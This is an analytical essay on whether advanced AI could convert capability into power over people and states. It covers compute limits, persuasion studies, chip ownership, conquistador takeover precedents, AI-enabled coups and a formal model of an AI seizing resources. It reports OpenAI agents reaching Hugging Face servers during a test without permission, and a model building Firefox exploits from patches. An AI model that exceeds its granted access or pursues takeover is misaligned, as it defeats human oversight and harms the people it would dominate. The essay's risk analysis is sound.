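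The energy needed to erase information becomes a constraint sooner. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so all the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about $6 \times 10^{37}$ erasures a second. If testing a key takes one erasure, a computer with that much power could try every 128-bit key in about six seconds, but it would need more than $10^{31}$ years to try every 256-bit key. Reversible computers could in principle avoid some of this energy use, though Lloyd's limit would still apply.

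Brute force soon fails when problems grow exponentially, and some people conclude that AI must reach a limit too. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lays out this argument in order to dispute it. On this view, most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to classes of problems that grow steeply harder with size, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Its rewards would then be only slightly larger, and AI would change little.

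The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applied this to machines that design better machines. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence $N$ takes $N^2$ units of effort. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind of intelligence only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$, about 70% as intelligent as itself.

That holds only if the AI spends no more than one unit of time on the job. On the same assumptions, the human team, with an intelligence of 1, needed four units of time to build an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI would need eight units to build one with an intelligence of 4, which would need sixteen to build one with an intelligence of 8. Progress would slow but not stop, and more hardware would speed it up again.

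Gwern also points out that the daunting results in complexity theory mostly concern finding perfect answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a classic hard problem, yet researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 places. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more bluntly that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI.

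Complexity theory helps predict which tasks will continue to need a lot of computation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Complexity no bar to AI* replied that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, since sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, considers it a better foundation for thinking about AI than vague intuitions about intelligence. But complexity theory doesn't predict whether machines or people will win, because people face the same hard problems and also use rough methods. As Aaronson put it in a passage that Gwern quotes, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us.

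Turner answers the complexity objection with the example of Hitler, who in his view came close to taking over the world. Nobody would argue that Hitler was bound to fail because planning supply lines to North America was an NP-hard problem. Turner exaggerates how close Hitler came, since the German army never crossed the English Channel. But the main obstacles were the British air force and navy, and British planners couldn't solve NP-hard problems efficiently either.

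### Would more computing keep helping?

Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions on this question, and neither discusses the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that extra computing power helps a great deal with well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems, but brings diminishing returns in the real world, because societies, markets and ecosystems keep producing surprises and nobody has enough reliable information about them. For example, no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has moment-to-moment data on what people feel and do.

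Heylighen also argues that no computer could ever find the best plan for an open-ended goal. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{2000}$ possible versions. Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can have performed no more than about $10^{120}$ operations so far, far too few to compare every version. Heylighen infers that a machine could never eliminate all possible obstacles to its goal, which might include termites, sunspots and every living person.

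This argument is right about perfect plans but has little bearing on good ones. Language models write 500-word answers without comparing $10^{2000}$ alternatives. Heylighen explains that they go straight to plausible continuations, and he thinks the human values in their training text guide that choice. He may be right, but a chess program needs no human values to ignore nearly all possible games and still beat the best human players. A machine seeking power would only have to deal with the obstacles it actually met.

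Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. They would call a system superintelligent only if it could reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They write that even such a system would face limits, including the speed of light, imprecise measurements, undecidable problems, experiments that run in real time, and the time it takes to build things.

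The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Genewein and colleagues also write that simply adding computing power to a brute-force search fails on nearly all realistic problems. If a planner has 30 options at each step and examines every sequence, ten billion times as much computing power lets it look fewer than seven steps further ahead.

These writers disagree mostly about what the extra computing would do. Heylighen imagines a single mind trying to make better predictions from limited data. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers could instead run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each much faster than a person. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers made the same argument by imagining ten trillion clever people working together and thinking at a hundred times normal speed. Such a group couldn't forecast next month's weather, but it could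 do a lot that humanity can't.

That seems a better argument than any appeal to AIXI, though it assumes that somebody has built a human-level system and that its copies would work well together. Genewein and colleagues say it is still an open question how much identical systems gain from cooperating. The ten trillion people in the reader's example also had trillions of robot bodies.

### Better methods on the same machines

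Computing power is also a poor measure of what a machine can do because methods improve. Genewein and colleagues collect estimates of how fast they improve. Researchers fix a level of performance, such as the accuracy that the image-recognition program AlexNet reached in 2012, and measure how much computation later methods need to reach it. Each year, the computation needed has fallen to about a third of what it was the year before. In a newer estimate for modern AI models, based on several benchmarks, it falls to about a sixth each year.

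| Source of growth | Each year | Over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.5 times | 8 times |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 98 times |
| Better algorithms | 3 times | 243 times |
| All three together | 11 times | about 180,000 times |

At these rates, a single chip running today's methods does the work of 243 identical chips running the methods of five years ago. At the newer estimate of six times a year, it does the work of nearly 8,000. The estimates are uncertain, and they apply only to training a model to a level that older methods could also reach, not to abilities that those methods wouldn't have produced however much computing power they used. Developers also find many of the better methods by running large experiments, so progress in algorithms depends partly on hardware.

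Even with a limited number of chips, a company could train more capable models by improving its methods. If a government froze the company's hardware and its methods kept becoming three times as efficient every year, in 2031 it could train a model that would have required 243 times as many of the same chips in 2026.

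## Does greater intelligence bring power over people and states?

Suppose that better methods and more hardware produce a system far more capable than any person at science, planning and conversation. People who fear such a system usually assume that it could overcome human opposition, while those who dismiss the fear often point out that many brilliant academics have no power over other people.

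### What counts as intelligence

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, podcast host Patel (2026) recalls being asked to define intelligence. He answered that it was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel writes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

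If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, a superintelligence is powerful by definition, because a system that couldn't achieve its goals wouldn't qualify. But then a machine that proves theorems and writes excellent software may not be intelligent in that sense, however good it gets at those tasks. People confuse two meanings of intelligence when they call a machine intelligent because it is good at mathematics, then conclude that it will be powerful because intelligent agents achieve their goals.

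In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and says in a footnote that he does not mean "achieving objectives". His definition leaves open whether intelligence brings power.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Carlsmith thinks greater intelligence often brings such power. Humans control their surroundings on a scale no other species has approached, and he cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as examples. He thinks something about human minds is central to explaining this. Brains also have to fit inside skulls, and their cells fire at most some hundreds of times a second, but machines need not share these limits. Bostrom (2016) writes in *Superintelligence*, first published in 2014, that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than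 on gorillas, and that the fate of humanity might come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

Carlsmith calls this kind of argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. A human with no education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People also choose how to train machines and what to connect them to, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved.

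The timing also weakens the argument. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time no human could have put a gorilla in a zoo. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and steam power spread in the last 250. Human brains did not become much more capable in those 250 years, but people inherited far more tools, knowledge and institutions.

The opening post of the online discussion *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* makes a similar objection. Perhaps humans were just intelligent enough to develop complex language, which let billions of them combine what they knew. A more intelligent machine would have no such advantage over people, because people already have language. A reply points out that computers are extremely good at storing accumulated knowledge, and that a copy of Wikipedia fits in 20 gigabytes.

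That reply seems right about speed. People took thousands of years to build up their knowledge, but a language model absorbs much of the written part during training, so the slow growth of human power is no reason to expect a machine's power to grow slowly. But the reply doesn't establish how much more a better mind could do with the same knowledge. Neither does the comparison with chimpanzees, because it covers only the step up to human intelligence, and the next step might bring much more power or much less.

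### A lead over everyone else

Besides citing the gorillas, Bostrom names the skills a machine would need. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to his book, lists several of these "superpowers". The machine could use strategy to overcome opposition, social manipulation to win support, hacking to steal money and hardware, and research to develop military technology. It might not need all these skills at the start, because a system good at AI research could improve its own intelligence and build the social skills it lacked.

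Together, these skills might give a machine a decisive strategic advantage. That advantage is a lead over rivals, so it depends on how fast they can respond. If the machine improved itself over a weekend, people might not notice in time. If it took ten years, other companies and governments would have similar machines, and people would have fixed many of the weaknesses it could have exploited.

Even a large lead may not be decisive. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. American leaders might have achieved more if they had been willing to start another war, so the value of an advantage also depends on how far its owner is willing to go in using it.

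The crucial premise in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline of the book's reasoning, is that a superintelligence would have "the cognitive and physical means" to control any resources on earth. A superintelligence has the cognitive means by definition, but it takes a separate argument to show that it would also have the physical means.

The person who raised the objection about language also suspected that extra intelligence would barely improve most important decisions, because too much information is missing. A superintelligence might pick an action with a 48% chance of success where a person would pick one with a 45% chance. Suppose that taking power requires ten steps, each with the same chance of success, and that a single failure ruins the plan.

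| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
| --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.034% |
| 48% | 0.065% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the chance of success at each step from 45% to 48% nearly doubles the chance of taking power but leaves it below one in a thousand. Raising it from 90% to 99% turns probable failure into probable success. In practice, a failed step is often less damaging than this calculation assumes, because the planner can try another route. Still, the value of the superpowers depends on how uncertain each step remains for the best possible planner, and nobody has measured that for a seizure of power.

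### Authority and trust

Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea of power, because their designers isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. In the real world, he argues, power comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Physicists do not run the world, and Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning than with height.

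He accepts that an AI could seek power and could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he objects that developers mostly train their systems to be good at economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that this kind of ability is not strongly correlated with power.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split intelligence into "capability and power" to rebut the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and expect people and organisations to keep most of the control. Developers can raise a system's capability by training it, but its power also depends on the access, money and legal authority that other people give it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor holds that even capable systems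 gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between greater capability and effects on society. A long chain would give people several chances to intervene.

Their critics include the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself within about a decade and to become enormously more capable. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* borrows an old joke that the usual objections to superintelligence would also prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has several dimensions, and it isn't obvious whether a very long, thin snake is bigger than a person. But a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person, just as Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

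This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence cannot be compared at all, but it does not address the difference between capability and power. A pilot decides where a jumbo jet goes even though the jet is larger than the pilot.

The group's better reply is that people give AI influence without much deliberation. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on cases such as hospitals' official tools for predicting sepsis, which spread slowly because mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project answers that many doctors simply opened ChatGPT. It cites one study in which 76% used it for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites press reports that the US government may have used a chatbot to calculate its 2025 tariffs, which the government denied. If the reports were true, a program with no authority would have affected much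 of world trade, although the president could have rejected its answer.

A system can also gain access before anyone formally deploys it. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers during a test, before anybody had decided to give them that access. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different properties, but a capable system may be able to take some of the access that institutions decline to give it.

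### Small gaps and large ones

A reader of Patel's post on his website, Dwarkesh, asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The question shows a weakness in the evidence about presidents and physicists. That evidence compares only humans, so differences in money, family and luck can easily hide the effect of differences in intelligence.

Suppose that a person's influence is simply an ability score plus a score for everything else, and that the two are unrelated. Ability has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people vary) of 15 points, and everything else has a standard deviation of 60. The correlation between ability and influence is then

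$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{15^2 + 60^2}} \approx 0.24,$$

which is weak. If two rivals differ in ability by $g$ points and chance determines the rest, the abler one has more influence with probability $\Phi\big(g / (60\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Lead in ability | Chance of having more influence |
| --- | --- |
| 15 points | 57% |
| 60 points | 76% |
| 300 points | 99.98% |

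Even if ability correlates only weakly with power among people, a rival that is far enough ahead in ability can still be almost certain to win. But this result depends on adding the scores for ability and "everything else". If ability instead multiplies what an agent already has, an agent that starts with nothing still has nothing, however able it is. A machine would also score below average on "everything else", since it cannot vote, hold office or own property in its own name. If it starts 300 points behind there, its lead in ability only makes the contest even. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth, so Patel's examples and the table are both weak evidence about a machine far beyond human ability.

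Patel thinks groups matter more than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with national outcomes, because smarter societies cooperate and save more. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

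Another reader accepted the comparison but thought it should not reassure anyone. The reader argued that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and transfer its memories, and that AI systems can communicate with each other more easily than with people. A reply to the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum described a scenario in which thousands of nearly identical copies each combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social sense. Few people in human organisations have both, and these organisations waste much of their effort on rivalry and misunderstanding.

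Copies could form an organisation, but it might not be united. Some of OpenAI's agents, for example, refused to join the attack on Hugging Face or worked against it. The organisation would also need other people's land, goods and permission until it could do without them, so it would start out more like a talented new company than a state.

### Cortés and his allies

If power comes from authority and trust, a newcomer has to acquire both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that a small force can sometimes do this very quickly, though he stresses that he is not a historian.

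Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, took the emperor hostage and for a time ruled the city through him. When the inhabitants rebelled, the emperor died and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and started a general uprising against them while smallpox killed people on all sides.

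By the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

In Peru, Francisco Pizarro used a similar method in 1532 with 168 soldiers, against an Inca empire suffering from a plague and a civil war. But the Spaniards did not complete the conquest until 1572.

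Kokotajlo infers that an AI could take over without godlike technology or more resources than everyone else combined. It could advise one human faction, help that faction defeat the others, and end up as the real ruler because enough people obeyed it to suppress the rest. Some readers objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. He added a caveat limiting the lesson to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his reading had not changed his overall opinion.

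Kokotajlo's best evidence on this point is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and some of his enemies had more cannons. But Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had more support from home than Cortés. Kokotajlo also exaggerates Afonso's success by writing that he had completed the plan by 1513. That year, Afonso attacked Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it.

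Other expeditions went much worse. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men inland through Florida in 1528. Four of them eventually reached Mexico.

The conquests are serious evidence that a small newcomer can overthrow a state. Where people already want to fight each other, a newcomer can supply a plan and some useful weapons and let them do most of the fighting. The conquests are much weaker evidence about intelligence, because the Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo credits the Spaniards with better technology, greater cunning and more experience of conquest. He suggests that an AI might make up for its lack of experience with intelligence, but the history of Mexico can't show that it would.

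### Persuading strangers

An AI adviser could win allies only by persuading them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits performance at these tasks and that skilled humans are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project replied that there is no reason to put the limit at the level of the best humans so far.

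*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports four experiments that tested persuasion directly in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers later added a follow-up survey.

In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers compared the changes in rating with those after a chat with an AI on a neutral topic. The debaters chose the issues, and the best human persuaders could win £1,000. The shifts below are in points on the rating scale.

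| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | Extra shift caused by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. For the last row, the researchers let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the estimates for individual humans exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans.

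The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes similar evidence that factual detail matters more than model size or tailoring a message to its reader, though studies of tailoring have conflicting results.

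So speed contributes to influence here, but a faster computer would add little, because the AI already writes 294 words in less than a second and most people need more than a minute to read them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, they increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's result is impressive, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving pennies to a children's charity does little, if anything, to harm the giver's own interests.

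Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. The policy conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier. Among the participants from those conversations who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

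### From a conversation to a government

Much smaller effects than these could decide an election. Suppose a campaign persuades two million voters to talk to its AI, and 3% of them switch from the rival candidate. Those 60,000 people would change the gap between the candidates by 120,000 votes, enough to decide a close national race. But the campaign has to find two million people willing to spend a quarter of an hour talking to its AI, and the participants in the experiments were paid volunteers. The rival campaign can also use an AI.

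Persuading people also doesn't guarantee their obedience. A person who has moved 13 points towards a policy has not agreed to break the law for the machine, let alone to keep obeying it after hearing the other side. The experiments involved strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. A general deciding whether to join a coup will usually want to know what the other generals will do, and a well-written message can't settle that on its own. A machine that talked to all the generals at once might settle it, but nobody has tested anything like this.

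The candidate, not the AI, would win the imagined election and could replace the AI the next day. Hackenburg and colleagues are more concerned about the people who use and control AI. Campaigns or governments with the best systems could gain an advantage over rivals. Even with equal access, the companies that control the systems could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

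## Can the owner of many computers turn them into economic or military power?

The companies that decide what their models will argue for also control the hardware that runs those models, whether they own or rent it. A company with a capable model and enough chips can run millions of copies at once and sell the copies' work or use it against a rival.

### From operations to copies

Suppose that a company's chips can perform $10^{21}$ operations a second on paper. Its model writes in word-pieces (short words or parts of longer ones), and each takes about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations. That would be typical of a model that uses a trillion parameters for every word-piece, since each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition. If a copy writes ten word-pieces a second and the company gets 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, it can run

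$$\frac{10^{21} \times 0.3}{2 \times 10^{12} \times 10} = 1.5 \times 10^{7}$$

copies, or 15 million. Each would write seven or eight English words a second, about three times as fast as people usually talk. Twice as many chips would run twice as many copies, and so would a model that needed half as many operations.

This calculation leaves out reading, which takes a model roughly as many operations per word-piece as writing does. If every copy read nine word-pieces for each one it wrote, the number would drop to 1.5 million. Companies avoid some of that work by saving the results for text the model has already read. But saved results take up memory, and a chip can fill its memory long before it reaches its limit on operations.

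Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has built an index of the world's capacity to run agents that takes memory into account. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that this capacity grew 4.6 times, while raw operations grew only 2.6 times. According to a Russian-language report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch also tested Nvidia's GB300 chip with the model Kimi K3 and got only about half the predicted output. The figure of 15 million could easily be several times too high or too low.

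Even with an accurate count of copies, we could not assume that each copy can do everything a human worker does. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Suppose copies take over the tasks that fill 90% of working hours at a firm that designs bridges. Engineers still have to do the other 10%, such as visiting the sites and signing the plans. With the same staff, the firm can design at most ten times as many bridges, whether it runs a thousand copies or 15 million.

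Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. If the model gets a building regulation wrong, every copy is likely to make the same mistake, so having a thousand of them check the plans may not help much.

### Who has the computers?

Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. An H100 can theoretically perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ of these operations a second, so the company in the example has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, each running 30 copies.

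Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a total of around 20 million. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which it presents as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. Counting by location instead of ownership, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch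 AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The companies that develop the leading models often use other companies' chips. The table gives the estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column applies the rate of 30 copies per H100-equivalent to these estimates.

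| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Copies, if it used every chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 52 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 47 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 36 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 30 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 18 million |

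OpenAI would have had to stop its research to run 52 million copies, since research and training took about half of its computing power in 2025. It also had no commanding lead, since its range overlaps with Google DeepMind's, and 52 million copies are much less useful against a rival that can run almost as many. All five developers together used only about 30% of the world's stock of computing power.

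### What the owner still needs from other people

Nvidia and other chip designers depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make and package their most advanced chips. They also need high-bandwidth memory. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, to be the tightest limit on growth in AI computing power by 2030.

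An owner who lost all these suppliers would not lose power immediately, because AI chips generally last several years. But the owner would soon fall behind, because the computing power that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The chips also need electricity. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Patel's interviewer said a gigawatt of AI computing rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so 1.9 gigawatts would cost roughly $19 billion to $25 billion a year.

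Few companies can pay for computing on this scale on their own. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that the five big American owners spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026. All except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so they depend on lenders and investors as well as customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, under contracts that give them little protection unless courts enforce them. A developer that openly defied its government could lose access to its chips, its bank accounts and much of its staff in the same week.

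The most direct military use of many copies is probably hacking. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch's researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, but the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

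At that price, a million dollars would pay for a thousand such attacks. Together they would be worth less than a thousand times as much as one, because many would exploit the same weakness and a single update could fix it. Stolen files, like the decoded messages before Midway, can help win a battle only if whoever holds them also has armed forces.

### Large sites are hard to hide

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips give governments a better way to control AI than data or algorithms do. Officials can detect chips, count them and deny them to people, and only a few companies can make the best ones. By contrast, anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on.

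*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, with the equivalent of about 12 million H100s. Epoch estimates that this is roughly 27% of the AI computing power in use worldwide. Such sites show up in satellite pictures, planning records and electricity contracts. Police can occupy them, a utility can cut off their power, and in a war an enemy can bomb their substations.

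People who live near data centres can also vote for politicians who oppose them. Many candidates in the American elections of November 2026 campaigned against data centres, and Understanding AI expects AI regulation to be near the top of the new Congress's agenda.

Being able to shut down a data centre helps only if somebody with authority wants to do it. If the government is misusing the site, its police won't shut it down. Most of the world's chips are also outside the largest sites. Thieves could carry out a trillion-parameter model on a disk or two and run it elsewhere. They would have trouble finding enough chips for 15 million copies, but a few hundred copies might be enough for some kinds of crime.

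### Could a few people take power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. A head of state may already have an army, a legal claim to obedience and access to the biggest computers. But even dictators have needed soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the state, and these people can refuse. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking might do enough of this work that refusals would no longer matter.

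Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that all 50 go along is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If machines replace 45 of them, the chance rises to $0.95^5$, or about 77%. In practice people watch what others do, so one refusal can prompt many more, and the chance with 50 people may be higher or lower than 8%.

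*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, warns that leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. A plotter might also secretly make AI systems that other people trust loyal to the plotter, or restrict the most dangerous AI abilities to a small group. The paper's summary names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and says that established democracies are not immune.

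How much AI would help depends on which people it replaces. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. The 15 million AI copies in the earlier calculation would nearly be enough to assign one to every inhabitant.

But the Stasi did not fail that autumn for lack of information. On October 9, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, the security forces did not fire on them, and the country's leader resigned nine days later. Copies that only read people's letters would not have changed the outcome. Armed robots that obeyed one man might have, but someone would first have had to build them and give them to him.

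The main weakness in the argument for the near future is that soldiers still have most of the weapons. Engineers would also have to build the loyalty into the systems, and any of them could refuse or tell others, at least until AI does that work too. Other governments and companies might have their own AI, and Davidson and colleagues want to keep it that way. They propose that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

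According to a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they couldn't easily use other people to control it. An AI with different goals could then take the power for itself. This risk is a good reason for plotters to hesitate, but it would make things worse for everyone else if they went ahead.

### When does it pay to take more?

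The economist Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model of an AI that has to spend resources to gain the power to take more. Everyone in it has a strength $s$ between 0 and 1 and can take everything from anybody weaker. People of strength $s$ hold resources $f(s)$. The AI wants only to make paperclips, starts with no strength, and must spend $c(y)$ to reach strength $y$. What it has left for paperclips is

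$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

The AI gains from growing slightly stronger as long as $f(y) > c'(y)$, meaning the next person's resources are worth more than the extra strength needed to take them. If this is true at every strength up to 1, the AI takes everything.

Suppose everyone holds the same amount, the total is 1, and the cost is $ky^2$. The AI then does best at $y = 1/(2k)$, or at full strength if $1/(2k)$ is above 1.

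| $k$ | Strength the AI chooses | Share of resources taken | Share spent on strength | Share left for paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1 | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

When $k$ is 1, the AI could take everything, but getting strong enough to do so would use up all of it. So it stops halfway, even though it has no concern for the people it spares.

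The AI also has to use resources it has already taken for each increase in strength. If the first step requires any resources, an AI with nothing can't begin, however much it would gain from later steps. Gans therefore needs a first step that requires none, and notes that philosophers usually have the AI persuade people or trade with them. A rich owner could instead pay for the first step.

Gans assumes that using power takes no resources and that people can't form coalitions. Both assumptions favour the AI. If the weaker half of the population could join forces to defend itself, the AI would need far more strength before it could take anything, and doing so might never be worth the effort.

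His main result, on self-improvement, assumes that the AI can become stronger only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would be stronger than the AI that switched it on and would spend everything on gaining more power, leaving nothing for making paperclips. An AI intelligent enough to foresee this would leave the specialist off and get its resources by voluntary trade. Coup plotters also have to choose whether to switch on such a specialist, but they may be less careful.

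Gans concedes that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself and still hold itself to its original goal. Copies might also get around his result. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't mind who makes them, its copies want the same thing, so it has less reason to fear them than to fear a specialist. An owner with enough chips could supply 15 million copies. Gans doesn't consider whether that many copies could make up for the lack of a specialist.
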